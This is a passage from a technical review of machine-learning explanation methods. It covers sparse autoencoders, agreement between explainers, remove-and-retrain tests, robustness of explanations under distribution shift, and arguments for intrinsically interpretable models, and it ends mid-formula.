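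The same question arises for sparse autoencoders, a common tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few features at a time. Researchers then treat the list as a dictionary of the model's concepts. But several different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations perfectly. Suppose a model represents a red object by an activation a, a square by b and a red square by a + b. A dictionary with the entries "red" and "square" rebuilds all three. A dictionary with a third entry, "red square", also rebuilds all three, and it needs only one feature for each. The quality of the reconstruction therefore doesn't show whether the model treats "red square" as a separate concept.

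Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite some evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on different models find common concepts, but add that the finer details depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. They assess four families of methods and judge that sparse autoencoders fail the standard of reproducibility. One could estimate how much of a dictionary comes from the model by retraining the autoencoder from different random starting values and counting the features that reappear. A dictionary of random features would provide a baseline, as random selections do for top-feature agreement.

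### Agreement as evidence of fidelity

Scientists often trust a result more when independent methods produce it, and the same reasoning can apply to explanations. Suppose two methods each name the most important of ten features, and each is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right feature with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on the same wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3/9 = 0.01. When they agree, they are therefore right 98% of the time. But if both methods always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no evidence, and the answer is right only 70% of the time.

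Many explanation methods share a source of error. LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the model on inputs with parts missing and fit a linear model to the outputs. On photographs divided into the same patches, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between them. This agreement is weak evidence that either method is faithful, because unrealistic replacements for the missing patches could cause the same errors in both. Agreement can also result from training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus between explanation methods a training objective for the model, so their agreement on that model is not independent confirmation.

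Schuster and Boge argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that explanation methods can agree and all be wrong. They therefore value agreement between methods only when each method by itself gives similar explanations for similar models or cases and different explanations for different ones. Guided Backpropagation, for example, fails the second of these tests because it produced nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. Schuster and Boge hold that explanations which fail these tests are unreliable, though passing them does not guarantee correctness.

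How well these criteria work depends on what makes two models similar. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs is usually enough, though it may sometimes be necessary to look at the architecture. If outputs are compared only on the training data, f = 4·x1 and g = 4·x2 count as the same model because their outputs there are identical. SHAP would then fail the criteria for giving the correct answers (2, 0) and (0, 2), while the version that gives (1, 1) for both would pass. Including inputs such as (1, 0) in the comparison would reverse these results.

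Lee and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that interpretations that stay the same when the input changes should help uncover faithful ones, and that robust interpretations from different methods should reveal common themes. This seems right as a way to narrow the search, since a claim that appears in one run and vanishes in the next is unlikely to be true of an unchanged model. But a reproducible claim can still be false. Lee and colleagues rate probes as reproducible, and the probe in the earlier example would recover x2 from two hidden units in every run, even though x2 has no influence on that network's output.

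They themselves call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, and their main example shows why. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as *el doctor*, the masculine form, and one neuron determines the choice. In the invented training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One researcher concludes that the neuron detects doctors, which would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Another concludes that it detects men, which would not imply that inference. Both interpretations fit every training sentence, so repeating the analysis on similar sentences would confirm both. Choosing between them requires testing the model on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor or a woman who is.

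## Out-of-distribution robustness of explanations

Unfamiliar inputs, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can reveal differences between explanations that agree on the training data, but they also cause two problems.

One problem arises when people make or test an explanation. LIME, SHAP and deletion tests run the model on artificial inputs, such as photographs with blanked patches, texts with missing words and loan applications with combinations of features that no real applicant has. The model's response to these inputs may reveal little about how it handles real ones. Another problem arises when the data change and people keep relying on an explanation that was right on the old data. This can happen even if the explanation was made without artificial inputs.

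### Inputs that only an explainer creates

Training fits a model to its training data but largely leaves its behaviour on other inputs undetermined. Suppose a linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 learns the two-input task by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Because x1 and x2 are equal in every training example, both weights move by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Training stops when the weights add to 4. Starting values of 0.5 and −0.3 become 2.4 and 1.6, while −0.3 and 0.5 become 1.6 and 2.4. A deletion test at (1, 1) correctly shows that x1 matters more in the first model and x2 in the second, but this difference comes from the random starting values, not the data.

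*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation". The taxonomy recommends making only realistic changes to the input, for instance by filling the gaps with a generative model. This adds a second model to check. Realistic changes can also hide which features the explained model uses. If someone removes x1 from (1, 1), a perfect generative model will use x2 to restore x1 to 1. The output of f = 4·x1 then stays at 4, as if x1 did not matter, and only unrealistic inputs can show which feature f uses. The conditional version of SHAP has the same weakness.

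Developers can also exploit an explainer's use of unusual inputs to make a biased model look fair.

### Removing features and retraining

If blanking the patch that shows a dog's head sharply lowers a model's confidence in "dog", the model may have relied on the head, but it may also have reacted to a blank patch unlike anything in its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's more than one million labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in its test images with the average colour. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still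 there, so lost information can account for only a small part of the original fall.

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
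3. For each version, train new networks from random starting weights and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Average the results of five networks.
4. Compare the accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A good ranking should cause a larger fall.

They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were related to the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. When they removed features without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

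Several popular methods did poorly on real photographs. On ImageNet and on collections of food and bird pictures, removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, at every level of removal. All three methods had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad also did worse than random removal, but two close relatives did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

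The three basic methods may have failed partly because of how their rankings treated negative attributions. Squaring the attributions alone raised all three slightly above random removal. Squaring does not change a ranking by absolute value, so the original rankings presumably used signed values and put pixels with strongly negative attributions last, although such pixels can matter as much as those with positive attributions.

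Other researchers found similar weaknesses on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) did not lower accuracy after retraining until 70% of the pixels were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports poor results for integrated gradients. GradCAM did well in both experiments.

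### What a result after retraining means

Retraining avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs, but it changes which model is tested. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures a series of new models, so its results indicate which features are important in the dataset more than which ones the original model uses. In the two-input example, a new model can learn 4·x2 if we remove x1 from all the data, or 4·x1 if we remove x2, and lose no accuracy in either case. Explanation A, which is true of the original model, therefore gets the same score as explanation B, which is false.

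Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both limits. They noted that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone, and proposed looking for a sudden drop as more features are removed. Such a drop can reveal that x1 and x2 duplicate each other, but not which of them the original model used. A fall in accuracy shows that the removed features carried information about the label. They consider it very likely that the original model used this information too, which is a reasonable inference but not something the test shows directly.

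A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions. If a map follows the outline of a bird, for example, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a successor called ROAD showed that the shape of the removed area contains information about the class. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values and does not retrain the network. Two other tests, F-Fidelity and GOAR, are also meant to protect the evaluation from the unusual inputs that deletion creates.

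ROAR and ROAD also favour blurred maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the area of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed random single pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on the network, but a rectangle removes whole parts of the bird.

Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before using them to rank pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons and ROAD scores in 78. Another kind of smoothing, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby, improved ROAR scores in 74 comparisons and ROAD scores in 76. The smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy among the attribution methods.

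They also constructed a case where maps that contain no information about the explainer or the model get a better ROAR score than the explainer's own maps. The label equals X1, and X2 is an unrelated coin toss. The explainer sometimes marks X1 as important and sometimes X2, and its map shows which. If every map is replaced with one that marks X1, the maps no longer depend on the explainer or the model. The ROAR score still improves, because removing X1 every time destroys all the information the data contain about the label.

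GradCAM's good results are somewhat suspect for this reason, since its maps are coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* includes a small test in which smoothing the maps from its own method brought that method's score close to GradCAM's. Song and colleagues do not want researchers to abandon ROAR, but they recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps along with the scores. This would help a reader compare two methods with equally smooth maps, but it would not solve the problem of redundant features.

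### What to put in a feature's place

Every attribution that relies on removal compares the input with a baseline, and the result depends on which baseline is chosen. In the earlier rent model, 300 + 12·(floor area) − 40·(distance), consider the flat of 50 square metres two kilometres from the centre. With a baseline of zero for both features, floor area contributes +600 and distance −80. If the baseline is instead an average flat of 60 square metres, five kilometres from the centre, floor area contributes 12·(50 − 60) = −120 and distance −40·(2 − 5) = +120. Both signs change, although each attribution is correct for its baseline. The zero baseline describes a flat with no floor area, which is harmless in a linear formula because the slope is the same everywhere, but a neural network trained on real flats might predict almost any rent for such an input.

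Infidelity scores also depend on which changes to the input one allows. Shanklin and colleagues' definition requires only that the model can accept the changed input. A photograph with a grey rectangle meets this condition, even if it is very unlike the training data.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways to remove a word from a text: hiding it from the attention layers, replacing it with a special mask symbol, deleting it, setting its numerical representation to zero, and averaging over plausible replacements from a language model. They used each method to remove the same random words from the inputs of two language models trained to classify texts, and measured the loss of accuracy. Hiding words and using the mask symbol reduced accuracy the least. On sentences from film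 reviews, setting representations to zero lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask symbol did. Averaging over plausible words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. The same words can therefore seem more or less important depending on the removal method.

Hase and colleagues nevertheless reject the usual criticism, which is that one can't tell whether a drop in confidence comes from the loss of information or from the strangeness of the input. They reply that for a single trained model there is no such ambiguity, because the output changed as a result of replacing the features. A model that had seen such inputs in training would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, while the model's responses to unfamiliar inputs also depend on its random starting weights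 and its designers' settings. Suppose a model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an explainer replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. No data determined the model's response to the symbol, yet every explanation compares the original output with that response.

Their experiments support this account. When they also trained models on inputs with words masked, the comprehensiveness scores of the selections found by random search fell on every dataset, by up to 24 percentage points. Some of the high scores for ordinary models therefore came from the models' unfamiliarity with masked words.

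The objection does not rule out explanations based on unusual inputs. In the linear model with weights 2.4 and 1.6, an attribution of 2.4 to x1 correctly describes the function. An auditor who wants to know how the model would treat an unusual application needs that number. The attribution is wrong only as a description of what the model learned from the data.

### When the data change

Unusual inputs can also arise without anyone creating them. At (1, 0), where the example model gives 4, explanation A is still right, but B is off by 4 and C by 2. If a share q of new inputs are (1, 0) and the rest resemble the training data, the average error is 0 for A, 4q for B and 2q for C. All three explanations have perfect fidelity on the training data, so testing them there would not reveal these errors. If x1 is the hospital marker and x2 the cloudy patch, such inputs would appear when the model is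 moved to a hospital that puts the marker on every X-ray. Staff who had been given explanation B would think that the model's output still depended on the lungs.

What counts as robust depends on whether an explanation is reused or made anew for each input. A surrogate or a dictionary of features is usually fitted once and then reused, so it can stop matching the model on new kinds of input. A heatmap is computed separately for each photograph, so the concern is whether the method still works on new kinds of photographs.

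*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a reused dictionary by fitting a sparse autoencoder to a small network's activations on familiar data, then gradually rotating and rescaling the input distribution while leaving the network unchanged. The gap in faithfulness and the error in reconstructing the activations both grew steadily with the size of the shift. A version that adapted to the new inputs kept the gap close to zero. Because the network stayed the same, the fixed dictionary's loss of faithfulness came only from the change in inputs. The network was a toy, however, and real data rarely change so smoothly.

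### A theorem about reweighted data

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) offers a general argument that a modest change in the data can expose an explanation's errors. Its theorem compares f_W, the true relationship between features and outcomes, with f_E, the predictor that an explanation implies. For each case, a loss between 0 and M measures how wrong a prediction is. On the original data distribution, P, the average losses of f_W and f_E differ by at most ε. But within some region R of the data, the average loss of f_E is higher than that of f_W by at least δ.

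Now give the region more weight. Draw a share λ of the cases only from R and the rest from P as before, and call the new distribution P′. The theorem states that

L(f_E, P′) − L(f_W, P′) ≥ λ·δ − ε,

where L is the average loss. The proof takes one line. The excess loss on P′ is (1 − λ) times the excess on P, which is at least −ε, plus λ times the excess in R, which is at least δ. To expose a gap of Δ, one sets λ = (Δ + ε)/δ, which is possible if Δ is no larger than δ − ε. No event becomes more or less probable by more than λ.

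Li uses "faithfulness" for closeness to the true relationship in the data, so f_W is not the black box being explained. The theorem is therefore about how well an explanation predicts the world. But the proof also works for fidelity if we replace the outcomes with the model's own outputs. The model then has no loss, and the surrogate's error becomes

error on P′ = (1 − λ)·(error on P) + λ·(error in R).

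Suppose 2% of a lender's applicants are self-employed, and a surrogate disagrees with the lender's model on half of them and on nobody else. The surrogate then disagrees with the model on only 1% of all cases, which looks excellent. If self-employed applicants replace a random 20% of cases (λ = 0.2), they make up 21.6% of the total, and the surrogate disagrees with the model on 10.8% of cases. It is debatable whether this shift is modest, since the group's share has grown more than tenfold. A small λ produces a large overall error only if the explanation is very wrong within the group being added.

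The theorem also assumes more than Li's summary suggests. Li argues that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs, and so must fail under a suitable shift. But the theorem assumes a region of error rather than proving that one exists. Explanation A, 4·x1, is simpler than the earlier network with two hidden units that cancel x2, but it gives the same output on every input, so no reweighting could expose an error in it.

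The shift also changes only how common existing cases are, so R must have had some probability before it, unlike (1, 0) in the two-input example. The theorem therefore does not cover wholly new inputs, where an explanation is untested and its errors could be larger.

Li adds that the shift leaves the ground-truth model "unchanged", but the theorem proves only that the ground-truth model's average loss changes by no more than λ·M. Since δ cannot exceed M, this limit is at least as large as the gap Δ that the shift exposes, so the ground-truth model might also predict noticeably worse on the new data. The fidelity version avoids this problem because a model's predictions always match themselves.

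Li concludes from the theorem that one should combine many explanations instead of trusting one. Combining them may reduce the errors, but the combined explanation also implies a predictor, and if that predictor has a region of error, the theorem applies to it too. The theorem is still a useful warning that a low average error can hide a high error in a small group, and that the group may grow. The practical response is to report fidelity separately for groups whose share might change.

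### Tests on new places and new subjects

In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) tested how explanation methods behave on real data of a new kind by leaving out one source of data at a time. One dataset consists of about 11,000 camera-trap photographs of animals at four locations. The researchers trained networks on photographs from three locations and used GradCAM to explain predictions at the fourth. They measured fidelity with an insertion test that starts from a blurred photograph.

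With ordinary training, fidelity fell by about a quarter, from 0.778 on familiar locations to 0.584 on new ones. It also fell with two training methods intended to help models generalise. With GroupDRO, which focuses on the group with the largest error, it fell from 0.742 to 0.597. With IRM, which is designed to find relationships that hold in every group, it fell from 0.612 to 0.520, the smallest drop but from the lowest starting value.

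The blurred starting image is an unusual input, so these figures reflect both problems. A network may respond differently to blurred photographs from a new location even if GradCAM describes the network equally well there. A random map would have provided a baseline, but the published tables do not include one.

In the second test, which used no deletion, Li and colleagues trained networks to use population, terrain and earlier development to predict how much of a piece of land was built up. They left one of nine world regions out of training at a time and explained the predictions with gradients. Their measure, scientific consistency, compares the resulting feature importances with those from models that experts have verified. It ranges from −1 to 1, and its average fell from 0.535 on familiar regions to −0.113 on new ones. Scores on the new regions varied from 0.855 in Oceania to −0.856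 in Russia.

This fall is striking, but it is hardly evidence that the explanations became false, because agreement with experts does not measure fidelity. A gradient is the exact slope of the model at a given input, wherever that input comes from. If the gradients for Russia contradict the experts, the network had most likely learned something that does not apply there.

Li and colleagues' remedy, called distributionally robust explanations or DRE, trains the model to have similar explanations across sources. It takes two examples with the same label but from different sources, such as coyotes photographed at two locations, and blends them:

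x = τ·x₁ + (1 − τ)·x₂,

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. The explanation of the blended image should then equal the same blend of the two separate explanations, and training penalises any difference. Since a model could satisfy this by spreading its attributions evenly over all pixels, a second penalty keeps the total size of the attributions small. The table shows the results on sources left out of training, for the camera traps and for a set of four general photograph collections. Mixup trains on blended images without using explanations, and CGC is an earlier method that also trains explanations to be consistent.

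| Training method | Fidelity, camera traps | Accuracy, camera traps | Fidelity, photo collections | Accuracy, photo collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.584 | 46.1% | 0.819 | 77.5% |
| GroupDRO | 0.597 | 43.2% | 0.766 | 76.7% |
| IRM | 0.520 | 47.6% | 0.760 | 78.5% |
| Mixup | 0.486 | 47.9% | 0.735 | 77.4% |
| CGC | 0.298 | 47.8% | 0.632 | 76.1% |
| DRE | 0.644 | 53.0% | 0.840 | 79.5% |

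DRE did best in every column, and on the land data it raised scientific consistency in new regions from −0.113 to 0.471. Li and colleagues also report much lower inconsistency between blended explanations, but this is expected because DRE minimises that quantity in training. Low inconsistency also means little by itself, since very small attributions differ little from one another whatever the model does. On one photo collection, keeping only the method's penalty on attribution size reduced inconsistency to 0.364, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 0.773 for the full method, but accuracy fell to 71.2%, below the 74.6% of ordinary training.

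Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) expected a similar decline for text, but in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* they found that fidelity scores often rose. They trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether reviews were favourable and tested it on reviews from other sources. They used five attribution methods: attention weights, attention weights multiplied by their gradients ("scaled attention"), the product of gradient and input, integrated gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. They measured fidelity by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each divided by the drop in the model's confidence when every word is removed, and reversed sufficiency so that higher scores are better on both measures.

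A random selection of words served as a control. The table gives the sufficiency scores of a model trained on Yelp reviews of businesses.

| Test data | Random words | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, as in training | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Scaled attention's raw score was better on film-review sentences than on the reviews the model had trained on. But the score for random words improved even more, so scaled attention's lead over them shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. On whole film reviews, the lead grew to 0.16. Integrated gradients did no better than chance on the sentences, and scaled attention was the only method that beat random words in every comparison. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on new data only if it does better than random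 selection. This is a sensible minimum, although comparing with random selection does not make the inputs with missing words any more natural.

They also tested select-then-predict models, in which one component selects some of the words and a classifier then sees only those. The classifier cannot use any other words, on old or new data, so fidelity in this limited sense does not need measuring, but accuracy may suffer. In 9 of 12 tests on new data, HardKuma, which trains both components together, was not significantly less accurate than a comparable model with access to the full text. The same was true in 5 of 12 tests for FRESH, which selects words with an attribution method and trains a separate classifier on them, and only when that method was scaled attention or DeepLift.

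These counts are encouraging but probably overstate robustness. Each result is an average of only five training runs, so a real loss could easily miss statistical significance. Some losses were large. With scaled attention, a FRESH model trained on Yelp had an F1 score of 59.3 on film-review sentences, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model. (F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives and has a maximum of 100.) The share of words selected also depended on the training data. HardKuma selected 57% of the words in film-review sentences when it had trained on them, but only 14% when it had trained on Yelp. A short selection may therefore reflect the extractor's training data rather than how little of the text matters.

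### Robust explanations and robust predictions

Li and colleagues treat a heatmap that highlights tree branches as an unreliable explanation. But if the network relied on the branches to recognise the animal, the heatmap is correct and the flaw is in the network. Their remedy fits this reading, since it changes the network and raises its accuracy on new locations.

An explanation is robust if it remains true of the model, whereas a prediction is robust if it remains true of the world. Suppose that infection really depends on the cloudy patch, so that the correct score is 4·x2. For a healthy patient with a marker, at (1, 0), the model wrongly predicts 4. Explanation A also gives 4, while B gives 0, which is correct for the patient. B passes and A fails if they are judged by outcomes, as in Li's theorem, although only A is true of the model.

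Chrysostomou and Aletras give examples of explanations that seem useful in this way. For a grocery review, a model trained on grocery reviews gave most weight to "delicious", while models trained on reviews of music and instruments relied on general words such as "good". If these explanations are faithful, they show what a model carries over from its training domain and where it might fail in the new one.

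A model can answer correctly on new data and still explain its answers badly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis, describes a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and writes a reason for its answer. In a test on 100 examples from each of two unfamiliar datasets, the reasons were correct for 30.64% of the correctly labeled examples on one dataset and only 1.92% on the other, where most reasons were nonsense or off topic. These figures measure whether a reason justifies the answer, not whether it describes the model's computation.

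The two kinds of robustness also require different evidence. A lender has to wait until borrowers repay or default to check predictions on new data, but it can check on the first day whether a surrogate still matches the model, because this requires only the new applications and the model's outputs. Matching outputs would not, however, reveal a change in what a named concept stands for.

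## The argument that intrinsic explanations meet the three criteria

A lender that explains its model through a surrogate has to keep checking that the two still match. If the explanation instead consists of quantities that the model uses to make its prediction, the check seems unnecessary, because there is no second object that could differ from the model. The argument for intrinsic explanations has one premise for each criterion:

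1. **Fidelity.** If the explanation is part of the computation, there is no gap between it and the model, so it is faithful by construction.
2. **Consistency.** A fixed model and a fixed input yield only one such explanation, so methods and repeated runs cannot disagree.
3. **Out-of-distribution robustness.** The model carries out the same computation on every input, so the explanation stays true of the model on inputs unlike the training data.

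In symbols, a model with an intrinsic explanation has the form

f(x) = r(e(x), z(x)),

where e(x) is the explanation, z(x) is the list of features it refers to, and r is a simple rule, such as multiplying and adding, that turns them into the prediction. This equation is the model's definition, so it holds for every input. A surrogate only approximates f on the inputs that somebody used to fit it. Computing e(x) also involves no random sampling, so unless the model itself is random, the variance over repeated runs is zero.

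In the two-input example, f(x) = 4·x1, the explanation e(x) is the pair of coefficients (4, 0), and r multiplies them by the inputs and adds the results. Anyone who reads the formula gets explanation A, whether the input is (1, 1) or (1, 0). Reading a formula requires no data, so the training data cannot lead the reader to explanation B or C. Reading the network with two hidden units takes one more step of algebra: 2·(x1 + x2) + 2·(x1 − x2) = 4·x1. The result is the same formula, but the reader also learns that the network uses x2 before cancelling it.

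Advocates of intrinsic explanations have mostly argued for the premise about fidelity. Fewer have claimed any kind of consistency. Fewer still have made claims about unfamiliar inputs, and those claims are too narrow for the argument.

### Rudin's argument from fidelity

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) gives the best-known version of the case. She defines an explanation as a second model that should replicate most of a black box's behaviour. If this second model were completely faithful to the black box, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that people use alongside a black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. She allows one exception, for a black box that was already interpretable.

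The argument is a dilemma, because either the surrogate misdescribes the model on some inputs or the owner could replace the model with the surrogate. The network with two hidden units could be replaced by 4·x1, which gives the same output on every input. The dilemma applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model, and not, for example, to a gradient at one point, which can be exactly right without being able to replace the model.

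Rudin adds that near-perfect agreement is not enough. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person given a single explanation cannot know whether it is one of the wrong ones. She concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and that COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. ProPublica's model would then be like explanation B, which credits x2 because x2 is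 correlated with the input that the model uses. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Her alternative is a model simple enough to read. To predict arrests, she presents a list of three if-then rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. The rule that applies to a defendant is both the prediction and the reason for it, and the defendant can check the facts it depends on.

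A heatmap tells us less than an intrinsic explanation, even when it correctly shows which parts of an image a network uses. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same because a heatmap marks the important pixels but leaves out what the network does with them.

Interpretable models would not help a court or a hospital if they predicted badly. Rudin holds that for data with meaningful features, such as age or income, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In her team's project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpretable results helped the team correct the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions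 that deeply affect lives unless its deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. This rule would probably exclude nearly all black boxes from those decisions.

Rudin's argument is about fidelity. Her warning that a surrogate may be inaccurate in parts of the feature space also concerns how well the surrogate matches the model. Her argument does not depend on repeated runs or on changes in the data.

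### La Rosa's case for intrinsic methods

La Rosa makes a similar case for methods that draw on a network's inner workings. He says extrinsic methods struggle to capture the complexity of deep networks, are biased by the choice of external means, and take too long to reach a reliable approximation. Intrinsic methods, he argues, tie interpretability directly to the model's design and are generally faster and more faithful. He concedes that they usually fit only particular architectures or training procedures, and that self-explainable networks can perform worse than ordinary ones.

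Fidelity is the only one of the three criteria that La Rosa claims intrinsic methods meet. His complaint about bias is close to a complaint about consistency, since a different surrogate could give a different answer, but he does not argue that intrinsic explanations agree with one another or hold on unfamiliar data.

One of his own designs shows how an explanation can come out of the prediction itself. It classifies graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. A layer near the end of the network stores a set of prototypes, each of which training ties to a real fragment of a training example so that people can look at it. For a new molecule, the layer measures the similarity s between every atom's representation and every prototype. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and the classifier weights these values to reach a prediction. The attribution to atom i reuses the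 same numbers:

e(i) = Σ wⱼ·sᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over the prototypes j that belong to the predicted class, and wⱼ is the classifier's weight for prototype j. If an atom has similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to two prototypes with weights of 2 and 1, its attribution is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.

La Rosa tested these attributions by masking the most relevant features and recording how far the probability of the original prediction fell. In most cases his attributions did better than DeepLift and GNNExplainer, an extrinsic method for graphs. This supports his claim about fidelity, but the extrinsic methods explained a different network, one without prototypes, so the comparison also reflects how sensitive each network is to masking. The attributions are also not purely steps in the computation, because when the network classifies a whole molecule, only the highest similarity for each prototype reaches the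 classifier. An atom can therefore receive credit for a similarity that the network computed and then discarded.

### Coefficients that depend on the input

An explanation in a linear model cannot have this defect, because every coefficient goes directly into the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to keep this property while making the model more powerful. They let the coefficients vary with the input:

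f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x).

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly concept i is present in the input, and θᵢ(x) is the coefficient that a neural network computes for it. The explanation is the list of concepts and coefficients. The concepts can be the raw features, quantities that experts choose, or quantities that the model learns. For learned concepts, extra training penalties make the model describe each input with few concepts and preserve enough information to reconstruct the input. People can look at the training examples in which each concept is strongest.

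The formula alone guarantees very little. With raw features as concepts, the model 4·x1 can also take the form

f(x) = (4 − x2)·x1 + x1·x2.

The outputs are the same on every input, but at (1, 1) the coefficients are 3 and 1 instead of 4 and 0. A reader would conclude that x2 contributes to the prediction, although changing x2 does not change the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

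They therefore add a penalty that makes the coefficients behave like the slopes of the model:

penalty = ‖ ∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ·J(x) ‖.

Here ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the inputs. When the concepts are the raw features, J(x) is the identity matrix, so the penalty is the distance between the coefficients and the slopes ∇f(x). In the example, the slopes are (4, 0). The coefficients (3, 1) differ from them by (1, −1), which gives a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The coefficients (4, 0) have a penalty of zero.

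Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times this penalty. A very large λ would restrict the model severely. If the penalty were zero everywhere and the concepts were raw features, the output, apart from a constant, would have to double whenever all the inputs doubled.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola claim that their models' explanations meet two of the three criteria, or versions of them: faithfulness and stability (consistency across similar inputs). The models' additive form makes faithfulness easier to test. Setting θᵢ to zero removes a concept without blanking out any part of the input, and the sum falls by exactly θᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x).

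Stability has to come from training. They measured it with the local Lipschitz estimate described earlier, but for their own networks they divided by the change in the concepts instead of the input. Their networks were consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. They could use derivatives to search more thoroughly for the worst nearby input for their own networks, while the search for the other methods was again limited to a number of attempts. This favoured the other methods, since a weak search can miss their worst cases. However, the measure depends on the units of each explanation, and small numbers make an explanation look stable.

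Accuracy fell little on simple data. A network for recognising handwritten digits was 99.11% accurate without the penalty and 98.7% with the largest λ tested. On COMPAS data, with default settings, a self-explaining network reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for a standard linear classifier.

### PiNets and the second look

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that an intrinsic explanation does not necessarily describe how a model makes its predictions. A network might compute attributions alongside its prediction without using them, so that they are only a rationalisation. Or it might use them, but transform them so much afterwards that nobody can tell how they affect the output.

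They propose a stricter condition, immediate precedence, to fix this. The model must produce the explanation first and then use it directly, in a simple operation, to make the prediction. The features the explanation refers to must also be unambiguous. The condition excludes gradients, because the network does not compute them before its prediction.

An ordinary deep network already ends in a simple operation, because its last layer usually takes a weighted sum. But the features in that sum are internal quantities that nobody can read. PiNets (pointwise-interpretable networks) use readable features and put the complexity into the coefficients:

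y = a + Σ π_d(x)·z_d.

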